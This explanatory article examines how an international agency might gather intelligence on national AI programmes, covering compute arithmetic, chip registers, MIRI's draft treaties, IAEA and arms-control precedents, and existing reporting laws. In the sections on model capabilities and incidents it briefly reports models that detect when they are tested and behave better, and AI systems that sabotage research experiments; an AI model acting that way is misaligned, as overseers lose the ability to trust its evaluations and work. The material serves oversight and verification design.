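# Intelligence Collection on National AI Programmes by an International Agency

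## What it means to collect intelligence for an international AI agency

Intelligence collection by an international agency is a proposed way for governments to keep track of each other's work on advanced artificial intelligence (AI). A standing agency would gather information on who is building the most capable AI systems, where, and with what equipment. It would do this continuously and according to a plan, without waiting for an accusation. The idea borrows heavily from nuclear arms control, where the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons.

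As of December 2026, no AI agency with such powers exists, so far as the public record shows. Governments have discussed the dangers of AI, for instance at a global summit in November 2023, and public figures such as OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman have pointed to the IAEA as a model (Wasil, 2024, *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*). Claims about how such an agency would work therefore rest on draft treaties, technical studies, the monitoring that researchers already do with public data, and the history of older arms control bodies.

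The agency would collect intelligence on each state's national AI development programme, meaning all advanced AI work under that state's jurisdiction. This includes work by companies and universities as well as government laboratories, so a state can have a very large national programme that its government never planned.

### Knowing, watching and checking

Intelligence has no settled definition. A CIA article (2023) mentions a workshop of practitioners and academics at the research organisation RAND that looked for one and found no consensus. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2023) defines foreign intelligence as information about the "capabilities, intentions, or activities" of foreign governments, organisations and persons. *What is Intelligence?*, an explainer from the ODNI, which oversees the US intelligence services, lists uses of intelligence that include warning of threats and judging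 how a policy would turn out. An international agency would have to broaden the concept slightly, because no state is foreign to it and the governments it watches are also its members.

Monitoring and verification are terms from arms control. Ifft's *Witness for the Prosecution* defines monitoring as gathering data relevant to an obligation in an agreement, and verification as the political judgement of whether a party is meeting that obligation. People often use "verification" for both. Inspection teams may report an "ambiguity" but not a "violation", because that judgement may need information that was not available at the site that day.

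An analyst collects intelligence when she spots a data centre, a building full of computers, in satellite images and finds customs records suggesting that its owner imported ten thousand AI chips. The long roof, new electrical substation and rows of cooling units give her a fair idea of what the site is for, and she needed no treaty to find out. If the state has also promised to report every chip that enters or leaves, someone who photographs the site each week, logs its power use and keeps a camera on the loading dock is monitoring it. Verification means comparing this evidence with the rule and deciding whether the state has kept its promise, since even an enormous, closely watched site can be legal.

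An agency can collect intelligence before any rules exist. It could spend years locating the world's large data centres before states agreed to any limits on what happens inside them.

### What an AI programme is made of

An AI programme needs chips, electric power, data, algorithms and skilled people, which it brings together in a training run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit, defines a training run as any computational process "that optimizes an AI's parameters". Parameters are the numbers inside a model, and the largest systems have hundreds of billions of them or more. During training, software feeds the model a batch of data, measures how far its output is from the target, and adjusts the parameters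 slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this, batch by batch, over an enormous body of text and other material. Developers call the long initial stage pre-training and later refinement post-training. Running the finished model for users is called inference.

The size of a run is the total number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, or FLOP, that it performs. The unit for hardware is the H100-equivalent, the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, which is rated at 990 trillion such operations a second. An agency can use the two units to work out what a given site could do. Sixteen H100s running at their rated speed would need about two years to complete 10²⁴ FLOP. The ten thousand chips in the example above would need about 28 hours, or a little over two days at half speed.

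Some ingredients are much easier for an outsider to find than others. Chips are physical, expensive and come through a narrow channel. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), an abridgement of the same agreement, notes that Nvidia designs most of them and the Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates them, using machines that come only from the Dutch firm ASML. Power is also hard to hide, because a big site needs a big supply. Data and algorithms are harder to find, because either can cross a border in a file. People fall somewhere in between. Scher and colleagues guess that only thousands or tens of thousands worldwide could contribute to frontier research (work on the most advanced models), which is few enough to keep track of, and these people can also tell an agency what they know.

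Algorithms also affect how much a programme can do with its other ingredients, so an agency that counted only chips would gradually lose track of what those chips could do. Scher and colleagues rely on an estimate that the operations needed to reach a fixed level of ability fall by a factor of three each year. If that pace held, an ability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²² in a little over four years. Progress can also come in jumps. According to the same line of research, the transformer design behind modern language models produced a sevenfold saving by itself.

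An agency that counts chips learns little about their purpose, because the same racks can serve chatbot customers one day and train a successor model the next. Nuclear analysts face the same problem. Bowen, Dover and Goodman, in *Intelligence and Nuclear Proliferation*, separate capability, which tends to leave evidence such as buildings and purchases, from intention, which is far harder to discern.

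### Collecting before anyone complains

Proactive collection means gathering information continuously and by plan, while reactive collection begins only after a complaint or an incident. Arms control bodies do both. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects declared sites on a regular schedule. It can also make short-notice visits to suspected sites, called challenge inspections, which Wasil says can begin within 12 hours of notification. The treaty banning all nuclear tests, which has not entered into force, has a similar design. Its drafters planned a network of 337 facilities to monitor continuously for explosions, with on-site inspections only when a state requests one.

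Waiting has worked tolerably in the nuclear field, partly because developing nuclear weapons is slow. In Wasil's account, Iran began a secret programme around the turn of the century, and the IAEA inspected and found a breach only after Iranian whistleblowers exposed it. Despite the late discovery, there was still time for sanctions and years of negotiation.

Inspectors have less time with AI, because a large site can complete a training run of worrying size in days or weeks, and the result is a file. Once a developer has published a model's parameters, nobody can realistically stop people from using them, as Scher and colleagues concede about the many models already released. An inspector who arrives after a complaint may find the chips running something harmless and the model already gone.

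Most of the work also happens inside private companies, so a government may not know much about its own national programme, let alone a rival's. Companies keep much of this information private. When Scher and colleagues charted the computing power behind notable models, they had confident estimates for only some because there was too little public data. In 2025 the same researchers thought that governments probably did not yet run large secret facilities, but that this could change as they came to see AI as strategic. If they are right, an agency that starts early can map facilities while few are hidden. Starting late would also leave it with a stock of existing chips whose locations nobody recorded, which even perfect tracking of new chips would not reveal.

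However, continuous collection, unlike an investigation prompted by a complaint, starts without a specific reason to look. It mostly affects people who are doing nothing wrong, and states have to accept it before they have seen any harm. Wasil notes that the IAEA was created after the bombing of Japan had made the danger obvious to everyone, whereas experts still disagree about whether and when AI would threaten global security. The argument from speed seems strong enough to justify continuously monitoring the few things that are slow to build and hard to hide, mainly chips and large data centres, but it is weaker as a case for monitoring researchers.

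### Who can find and who can inspect

Governments already collect intelligence on each other, but an international body can add to what they do. In *International Verification and Intelligence*, Acton (2014) argues that national intelligence services and international verification organisations have complementary strengths. The services are flexible and better at finding preliminary evidence of clandestine activity. The organisations have legitimacy. Because states accept them as proper authorities, they can send inspectors into declared sites and confirm or disprove allegations of cheating. Combining these strengths requires the services to share some of what they know, which Acton calls both controversial and critical to effective verification.

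The Iranian enrichment plant near Qom is an example of this arrangement. American, French and British intelligence found the site, inside a mountain, while it was still under construction. Iran realised this and sent the IAEA a short, vague letter about a second plant. In September 2009 the leaders of the three countries made the intelligence public, and afterwards, according to Bowen and colleagues, the plant came under IAEA safeguards, the system for checking that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The three intelligence services had located the plant but had no right to enter it, whereas the IAEA could send people inside.

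Two powers with good satellites can sometimes verify an agreement without an agency. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Washington and Moscow could not agree on a number of on-site inspections in the early 1960s, so they banned only the nuclear tests that each could detect from afar. For that treaty and the two missile agreements of 1972, each side relied only on national technical means (NTM), a state's own remote collection by satellite, sensor or signals interception. On-site inspection arrived with the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. AI is more likely to need on-site inspection because a training run, unlike a missile silo, can't be recognised from above.

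Most countries could not do the remote part anyway. Ifft asks how a state such as Bolivia could judge technical claims about Iran, and says many smaller states leave such conclusions to the relevant international body. He adds that after 2003, when nobody found the weapons of mass destruction that Washington had said Iraq had, most of the world came to trust respected international bodies over any single country.

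The intelligence services in Acton's division of labour are fallible. Bowen and colleagues, summarising several historical studies, suggest that US intelligence has been wrong more often than right in predicting when a country might become able to build a nuclear weapon. A service provides leads, and some of them are bad. They are also third-party information, meaning one state's account of another, and recipients have often suspected the motives behind them.

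### The IAEA's three streams

The IAEA has had to make handling such leads routine. It sorts everything it learns about a country by source. The IAEA's *Information collection and evaluation* lists three sources: the state itself, the IAEA's own safeguards work in the field and at headquarters, and "other relevant information", which covers open sources and third parties. The volume of information is large. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 facilities and other locations.

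The state itself provides the great majority of this information in declarations, which are formal statements about its own material and sites, including accounting reports, plant designs and advance notice of transfers. One declaration is an itemised list of all the nuclear material at a facility, with its type, quantity, form and place. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looks for AI counterparts to 24 IAEA verification tools. For the itemised list, she proposes an inventory of all the hardware in a data centre, from chips to cooling systems, but rates its feasibility as low because no body exists that could require it.

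Inspectors are the next source of intelligence. In nuclear plants, they take samples and measurements and leave seals and cameras behind. For AI, Scher and colleagues propose giving inspectors ongoing physical access to the chips at first, because nobody has yet built a reliable way to check remotely what a chip is doing.

The last stream covers everything else. Krawec describes an IAEA database that collects news reports, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts by keyword and updates twice a day. Software tags each item by country and facility and predicts how relevant it is, and then an analyst with a portfolio of countries keeps or discards it by hand. The stream also includes commercial satellite images and tips that states volunteer about each other, though the IAEA calls these tips a very small part of the whole. Krawec finds a similar database on AI the most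 feasible tool, because researchers could build it from public material without the consent of any state or company.

IAEA analysts check whether a state's declarations agree with one another, then whether they agree with inspectors' measurements and information from outside sources. When something does not fit, the IAEA takes it up with the state. The last stream is small but especially important for finding undeclared sites, which are facilities that a state should have reported and did not. These sites appear in no declaration and on no inspector's itinerary, so the agency has to learn of them from other sources.

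An AI agency would probably rely on outside information more than the IAEA does, at least in its early years. States are legally required to make nuclear declarations, which cover material that can be weighed. They have no international legal duty to declare their AI programmes yet, and algorithms cannot be measured in the same way. Krawec takes no position on whether the world should have an "IAEA for AI", an analogy that many have dismissed as unworkable. Her feasibility ratings are one researcher's judgement of individual tools, and a tool can be useful for AI even if the IAEA's institutional model is not.

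### Two drafts of an AI agency

MIRI has twice written out what an agency might look like. Its researchers believe that superintelligence, AI that outperforms humans at every cognitive task, would most likely kill everyone if developers built it with present methods. MIRI wrote both texts to prevent that.

MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* (September 2025) would set up an International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA) open to all states, with a fifteen-member executive council. In the November 2025 agreement by Scher and colleagues, the council would start with only the United States and China, each with a veto. A Coalition Technical Body under the council would do the daily work.

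The two drafts contain nearly the same prohibitions. Both would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and any post-training above 10²³ FLOP. Developers could go ahead with runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP only after their state had reported them and the new body had had a chance to refuse. States would have 120 days to move every cluster of chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth in 2025, into declared facilities. Some research would also become illegal, because better algorithms bring gains every year. These limits are severe, since MIRI cites an estimate that by 2025 developers had already trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the proposed ceiling.

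MIRI's team say that they are not policymakers, that their numbers are guesses, and that the political will for such an agreement does not exist. Their drafts are still useful to people who do not share their fears, because they specify where an agency would get its information. Both drafts include a division to consolidate that information. MIRI's *Article X*, the relevant part of the September text, lists intelligence gathered independently by member states and individuals who come forward with evidence as two key sources besides the states' own reports.

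The drafts differ on who sees the results. Under the September text, the ISIA would not share what it learned about a declared training run unless it found a violation. Under the November text, the technical body would pass that information to the United States and China to support their own checks.

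## What the agency would need to know about an AI programme

Nuclear inspectors count material against a fixed amount. The IAEA uses the term "significant quantity" for the approximate amount from which a state might be able to make a nuclear explosive, and puts it at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. If that much separated plutonium goes missing, inspectors aim to detect the loss within about a month, because a state could turn it into bomb components in days or weeks. The amount and the deadline largely determine how often inspectors visit a plant.

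AI has no such target, because the amount of computation needed for a given ability keeps falling and experts disagree about which abilities are dangerous. An agency would have to track several kinds of information at once, some of which would be out of date within days. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) rates how sensitive companies would find some of this data, and the last column of the table below draws on those ratings where they exist. The other entries are rough estimates.

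| Information | Decision it informs | How the agency could observe it | How fast it goes stale | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip stocks and data centres | Where to send inspectors; how large a run to expect | Declarations, sales records, satellite images, visits | Months | Moderate |
| Training runs, planned and done | Whether to approve, watch or stop a run | Advance notices, computer logs, inspectors on site | Days | High before a run, lower after release |
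| Model capabilities | Whether to restrict a model or warn other states | Public tests; supervised tests of unreleased models | Weeks to months | Low for released models, high for unreleased ones |
| Algorithmic advances | Where to set limits on computation | Papers, efficiency comparisons, review of training code | Months, with sudden jumps | Very high for a method, low to moderate for an overall figure |
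| AI's part in AI research | How often to revise everything else | Surveys, spending, chip use, outside assessments | Weeks to months | Low for staff opinions, high for AI's role in major decisions |
| Key staff | Whom to interview; where a hidden project might form | Public profiles, papers, headcounts | Months | Moderate to high |
| Security against theft | Whether a model is likely to stay where it is | Audits, simulated attacks | Days, once someone finds a new flaw | Very high |
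| Serious incidents | Whether to warn others or suspend similar systems | Company reports, staff, victims | Hours to days | Moderate to high |
| State intentions | How to interpret all the rest | Budgets, orders, speeches, intelligence | Unpredictable | Very high |

### Chips and training runs

From a count of chips, the agency can work out the largest training run that a programme could attempt:

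training FLOP = chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of their rated speed that the chips actually achieve. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another, so 40% is a reasonable figure for a well-run job. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second, which leaves 4 × 10¹⁴ useful ones. Ten thousand of them together perform 4 × 10¹⁸ a second and reach 10²⁴ FLOP after 250,000 seconds, or just under three days. The same arithmetic gives these times for other sites and other runs:

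| H100 chips at 40% utilisation | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 500 years |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | 9½ months |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 29 days |

Utilisation is the most uncertain number in the formula. An outsider can estimate a site's chips from satellite images and its power supply, but not how well the software uses them. The uncertainty has a fairly small effect. Ten thousand chips would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about four days at 30% utilisation and in a little over two days at 50%. An agency that only wants an upper limit on computation can assume 100%.

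The table also explains the numbers in MIRI's draft agreement. Scher and colleagues let people keep up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities because a forbidden run on so little hardware would be too slow to be feasible. At 40% utilisation, it would take five years to reach the 10²⁴ ceiling. They also wanted the limit to be high enough not to affect ordinary people, and very few individuals own that much computing power. MIRI compares it to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. To prevent owners from avoiding the limit by splitting a large cluster into small ones, the draft counts chips together if they share a site, have network links between them faster than 25 gigabits a second, or work on the same job. Three standard eight-chip servers in one building would therefore exceed the limit.

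The lower threshold of 10²² FLOP, above which developers must report a run and wait for approval, is harder to enforce because sixteen unmonitored chips can reach it in 18 days. The agency would therefore depend on developers' honesty or a tip to learn about runs on small clusters. The threshold is still useful at monitored sites, because runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP may use only techniques from an approved list. An inspector who found an unfamiliar method in such a run would have evidence of forbidden research.

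The agency would need to learn about runs early for the information to be much use. A site with 100,000 chips could pass the 10²⁴ ceiling in several hours, so a monthly list of completed runs would be little more than a historical record. MIRI proposes a report before each run starts, with the code, the data and the estimated FLOP. Inspectors could then ask for the model at chosen checkpoints and pause the run if something alarmed them. Chip stocks change more slowly, because a large data centre takes months or years to build, so the agency could update its estimates of them less often.

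The agency would need to know how sites are connected as well as how big they are. In distributed training, a developer splits one training run across several locations, and as the technique improves, many data centres can act as one. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expect that a state trying to break a ban would use this method, perhaps with a few thousand chips at each site. They therefore prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret buildings, although they want an agency to do both.

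### What a count of operations misses

Better algorithms undermine any fixed limit. If the operations needed for a given ability fall threefold each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, so does the size of the cluster worth monitoring. A limit of 16 H100s would fall to about five after a year and fewer than two after two years. MIRI puts an H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PCs, so the limit would shrink to a single home computer in roughly three and a half to five years. A developer evading the limit with 16 chips could also finish sooner by waiting. To match what 10²⁴ FLOP can achieve today, the developer could wait eighteen months for better methods and then train for just under a year, taking half the five years needed with today's methods.

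An agency could measure this drift without learning anyone's methods. Chan and colleagues propose reporting how much less computation a developer needs each year to reach the same test score. If it needs half as much, efficiency has doubled. They consider the figure only slightly to moderately sensitive, and less so if governments publish it for the whole industry. However, the figure does not separate better algorithms from better data, and some gains grow with the size of the run. In one comparison they cite, the transformer was about 6 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient with 30 times as much computation. An agency that estimated efficiency gains from small experiments could therefore badly misjudge the gains in large runs.

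A count of training operations misses even heavy use of a finished model, because running a model isn't training. Developers can get more from a finished model by letting it work longer on each problem or by running many copies. A model that uses 100 billion parameters at each step needs roughly 200 billion operations to produce one token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Ten thousand H100s working at only a tenth of their rated speed could produce about five million tokens a second, and an inspector looking for a training run would find none. Scher and colleagues concede that if a model could already cause catastrophic harm when people ran it, or could automate much of AI development, an agreement would have to control use too, with more invasive checks. They assume in their draft that the world stops before that point.

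Distillation leaves a similar gap. A developer trains a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one, which transfers some of the ability at a small fraction of the original cost. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so training an existing model with 8 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens of a stronger model's text would take about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP. This is a twentieth of MIRI's reporting threshold, and sixteen chips could do this training in under a day. The weaker model's compute total doesn't include the large run that trained the stronger model, which happened elsewhere, possibly in another country. To detect distillation, an agency would need to know where the training data came from, or learn from the stronger model's owner that someone had been collecting its outputs in bulk.

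### What the models can do

Since computation is only a proxy, the agency would also want to test the models. The results would help it decide whether a model needs restrictions and whether the FLOP limits are still set at the right level. Under MIRI's draft, the technical body could test new models to check the limits. It could share summaries of the results, but would keep the details secret unless its head judged that releasing them would reduce the risk of human extinction.

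Anyone with an account can test a released model, but unreleased models matter more for early warning, and the agency would need the developer's cooperation to test them. Scher and Thiergart identify some difficulties. The agency has to know that it is testing the real model and not a weaker substitute, and both sides need to keep their secrets during the test. Sealed areas within a chip that run only code both parties have approved might help, but the versions on existing chips may not withstand attack by a determined state. The tests may also fail to measure the right thing.

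Companies already publish many test results, and Chan and colleagues rate these as low-sensitivity information because good scores attract customers and recruits. They warn that companies may leave out weak results. A more awkward problem is that advanced models increasingly detect when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour, so a test for bad behaviour can make a model look better than it is. An agency should probably give worrying results more weight than reassuring ones.

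### How much of the research AI does

If AI systems do much of the work of improving AI, the agency's other information about a programme will go out of date faster. *When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, reports that observers disagree about how far this will go. Some expect fully automated research and a rapid acceleration, while others regard AI as one more research tool. The agency would not have to settle this disagreement in advance if it had regular data from inside the companies.

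Google DeepMind published an example of such data in October 2026. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* found that AI had not significantly accelerated the company's AI research from end to end, and that AI was automating some components of the work while humans remained involved.

A state could share findings as general as these every quarter without revealing how any model works, but the agency would need the underlying measurements to compare one quarter with the next. Such findings can also become outdated quickly. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that, in an interview published on 29 November, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. This statement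 and the October report could both be true, since AI may help with many steps before the whole process speeds up, or the situation may have changed within weeks. Either way, an agency that had received only the October report would have had an incomplete picture by December.

Outsiders have looked more closely at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI, spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR's team saw performance data for released and unreleased models, figures for training compute and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration,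 and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI assistance.

The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. An agency could reasonably conclude that Anthropic was speeding up, but would be unwise to write a rule that depends on the exact number.

The same case shows how sensitive the subject is. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the assessors found most informative. The company said it had removed confidential details that might help competitors move faster. Its own earlier report also had a public and a private version. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by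 a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but said those models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold. An agency that received only the headline figure, "less than two", would have missed how close the judgement was, so it should also ask for ranges and methods.

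OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses a wider set of measures, covering how much staff use AI agents and what this costs relative to human labour, how researchers spend their time, and how many experiments they run. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that, overall, the agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference systems. An agency would want results by type of task, because a single average could stay flat while AI took over one critical step.

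Outsiders can gather some evidence without a company's permission. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) presents early results from a test by the research group Epoch AI. In the test, recent models had to invent a training technique as good as one from a human-written paper they had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of chip time. This suggests that current AI is better at carrying out research tasks than at coming up with the original idea, although the results compare models against only one human invention. Outsiders can also test only the models they can get, which may be well behind those a company uses internally.

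The most systematic proposal comes from Chan and colleagues, who set out 14 indicators. They suggest that governments build systems for receiving some of them in confidence, possibly as totals for the whole industry, and name four promising candidates:

- how far AI takes part in high-stakes decisions, such as launching a training run
- incidents in which an AI system tried to subvert research, for example by sabotaging an experiment
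- how a company divides its computing power among research activities
- the share of research spending that goes on computing power

The two indicators about computing power look like the best starting point for an international agency, because accountants and system logs can supply them without revealing what the research is about. If AI is replacing human researchers, more computing power should go to running models inside the company, and the computing share of the budget should rise. Neither is proof on its own. For example, a company buying chips for a bigger training run will also spend a larger share on computing. The indicator on decisions is more direct, but Chan and colleagues rate it as highly sensitive, and it relies on staff who may have reasons to play down AI's role.

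### People, security, incidents and intentions

Information about key staff would help the agency choose whom to interview and notice a secret project being set up. If twenty specialists in large-scale training disappeared from public view in the same month, the agency would have reason to ask why. Chan and colleagues note that outsiders can already gather headcounts and hiring trends from sites such as LinkedIn. They suggest that companies break the numbers down by team and exclude people who only build products on top of existing models. A team might shrink because AI has taken over its work or because its funding was cut. Headcount could even grow until automation is nearly complete, because AI makes each remaining human task more valuable. Collecting names is more intrusive than collecting totals and could expose people to pressure from foreign services, so the agency should have a specific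 reason before it does so.

The agency would need to know how well a programme protects its models from theft, because a theft could make the agency's other knowledge out of date. A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. If someone steals it, a state with few chips and no record of large training runs could obtain an advanced model. Scher and Thiergart point out that an agency can hope to monitor every running copy of a model only if strong security keeps the parameters inside a known data centre. Auditors and hired attackers could test the security. Their detailed findings would help thieves, so a state might give the agency a simple grade and keep the list of weaknesses to itself. Even the grade could be out of date within days if someone discovered a new flaw in widely used software.

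Serious incidents include thefts, harmful uses of a model and cases in which an AI system acts against its operators. The agency would need to hear of these quickly to warn other states that run similar systems. For attempts by AI to subvert research, Chan and colleagues suggest recording what the system did, in what setting, how people detected it, how severe it was and whether it seemed deliberate or a misunderstanding. A raw count of incidents would be hard to interpret because some systems may evade detection, and a company with better monitoring will report more incidents than a careless rival. If the agency punished high counts, companies would soon start to under-report.

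A state's intentions are the hardest thing to observe and can change the fastest, since a government could redirect the same chips from commercial to military use with a single order. Budgets, procurement and official speeches offer hints, but governments guard their actual plans closely. Scher and colleagues' draft addresses part of this problem with a legal presumption that any unauthorised development that breaks the limits is an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer says about its purpose. The technical body would then not need to argue at length about motive, but the presumption would apply only after a breach and only to states that had accepted the limits.

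## What states could report about themselves

Companies already keep records of much of what an agency would want to know. A data-centre operator knows how many chips it has, and a developer knows when its next training run will start. A state could collect these facts under its own law and pass them to the agency as declarations.

Such reports usually go from companies to their government and then to the agency, because treaties bind states while most of the sites belong to companies. In the chemical field, each member of the OPCW has a national authority that gathers reports from industry and forwards them. The United States had to pass a law first. Scher and colleagues cite that law, the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, and Commerce Department regulations as a precedent for making private firms meet a state's treaty commitments. For AI, a state would need a law obliging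 developers and data-centre owners to report, an office with enough expertise to catch mistakes, and legal permission to send the results to the agency. No state is known to have all three, so the forms of reporting described below come from MIRI's draft agreement, existing domestic laws and researchers' proposals.

### From the company to the agency

A company that owns a data centre with 20,000 H100s and plans to train a new model there would first report an inventory. In Scher and colleagues' draft, the register lists the location, type and quantity of the chips in every cluster above the 16-chip limit, their serial numbers where available, and the links between them, which determine whether the chips can work together on one job. Krawec's broader inventory would add the rest of the hardware, including the cooling systems. The longer list takes more work to fill in, but it lets the authority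 check declared items against each other. For example, an official could question a declaration of 5,000 chips in a building with cooling for 20,000.

Neither list records who is using the chips. When an operator rents out its machines, the agency would learn where the hardware is but not who is training models on it. Adding a column for large customers would fix this, but operators would have to disclose some commercially sensitive information.

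The company would then have to keep the inventory up to date. Under MIRI's draft, states send a new register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips, whether within a country or across a border. The technical body must approve the move, and its inspectors may observe it. When chips go abroad, the sending and receiving states both coordinate the route, custody and receipt with the technical body, so it can compare their accounts of the shipment. Broken chips count as working ones until the technical body has certified their destruction. Otherwise, a company could report working chips as defective and use them elsewhere.

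Suppose the company now wants to start a run of 10²³ FLOP, which its chips could finish in about three and a half hours. MIRI's draft requires the state to report the run in advance and to let the technical body's staff examine the code and data under supervision, with a log of what they open. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then approve the run in writing. The technical body also approves a set of small changes beforehand, which the developer can make during the run if it reports each one.

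A useful notice would also name the site, the number of chips, the planned dates and the number format. The format matters because an H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Sixteen H100s need 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP with 16-bit numbers at 40% utilisation, whereas Scher and colleagues calculate 7.3 days with 8-bit numbers at 50%. Their draft counts the total operations in the format used or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so that a developer can't lower a run's reported total by switching formats.

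After training, the company would report the model's test results. A score alone would be of little use to the agency, because the same model can do much better with more attempts, more computing time or access to tools. The form should also record the exact version of the model and the test, who ran the test and under what conditions. It should record whether the developer had switched off the safety filters, because filters can hide an ability that someone who stole the model could easily use.

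Incident reports can be much shorter, at least at first. California's form, described below, has four entries: the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved a model the company was using internally. An international agency would also need to know which other companies or states run the same model, so it could warn them. The company could send technical details later in an amended report.

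Finally, the company or the state might volunteer more than the rules require. Krawec explains that states use the IAEA's Voluntary Reporting Scheme to report trade in uranium ore concentrates, extra information such as shipping routes, and transactions too small to fall under their obligations. They can also report more often, such as monthly instead of yearly. The AI counterpart of a small transaction might be the sale of eight chips to a university laboratory, which hardly matters on its own but would matter if there were fifty such sales to addresses on the same street.

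### Nuclear and missile precedents

The closest nuclear model for the chip register is the IAEA's physical inventory listing, an itemised list of all the nuclear material at a facility. The operator counts and measures the material and notes any changes since the last report. Analysts use the listing to check whether all the declared material is still there.

Krawec rates each tool on its technical difficulty, whether it needs cooperation between states, who might be willing to adopt it, and how soon they could. She calls the AI version of such reports "conceptually sound" but rates it low because no body can compel states to make them. If states created an agency, the main reason for the low rating would disappear.

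Krawec rates an AI version of the Voluntary Reporting Scheme as medium. It could start without a new body, and companies have some practice because they regularly publish system cards, which describe a model's abilities, risks and tests. She suggests adding summaries of computing use, known cases of misuse, participation in outside audits and the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Companies might agree in the hope of preventing stricter laws. But companies with something to hide can stay out of a voluntary scheme, and they are the ones the agency most needs help with.

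Missile treaties are a better guide to how often states should report. States have long declared weapons to their rivals. Scher and colleagues note that the parties to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 provided inventories of their large warships and promised to notify one another when they replaced any. The 1991 START treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union required much more. The two sides exchanged data on their long-range missiles, launchers and bombers, and a separate classified agreement covered coordinates and site diagrams. They updated the data every six months and sent notifications of changes in between.

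New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, kept this design. Each side sent a full set of data twice a year and reported many changes, such as the arrival of a missile at a different base, within five days. Every missile and bomber had a unique identifier, so inspectors could check the ones they saw against the data. By early 2023 the two countries had sent each other more than 25,000 notifications. Russia then suspended its participation, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

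Krawec studied only IAEA tools and does not rate this kind of exchange. It would probably work well for large AI chips, since they have serial numbers and tend to stay in one building for years. The main difference is that the missiles belonged to two armed forces, whose governments could order them to count everything, while AI chips belong to many companies. Even an honest government may therefore declare the wrong number. A six-month reporting cycle might also work for buildings but not for training runs.

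### What developers must already tell governments

Several jurisdictions already require AI developers to report information to a public authority. The table compares the main rules as of December 2026.

| Rule | Who has to report | Notice linked to training | Incidents | Chip inventory | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties above 10²⁵ FLOP | Within two weeks of crossing the threshold or knowing that the model will cross it | Without undue delay | No | In force; obligations for these models since August 2025 |
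| California, SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | None | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | No | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | None | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | No | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| China, algorithm and generative AI rules | Providers of public services that could influence opinion or mobilise people | None | Illegal content, with no fixed deadline | No | In force since 2022 and 2023 |

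The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring advance notice of a training run. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP matches the most advanced models, and therefore classes it as a "systemic risk" model. The European Commission's *Article 52*, the text of the notification procedure as of July 2026, gives the provider two weeks to notify the Commission after the model meets the condition or "it becomes known that it will be met". The law firm Freshfields infers that a notice may be due before training ends if the developer can reasonably foresee that the model will meet the condition.

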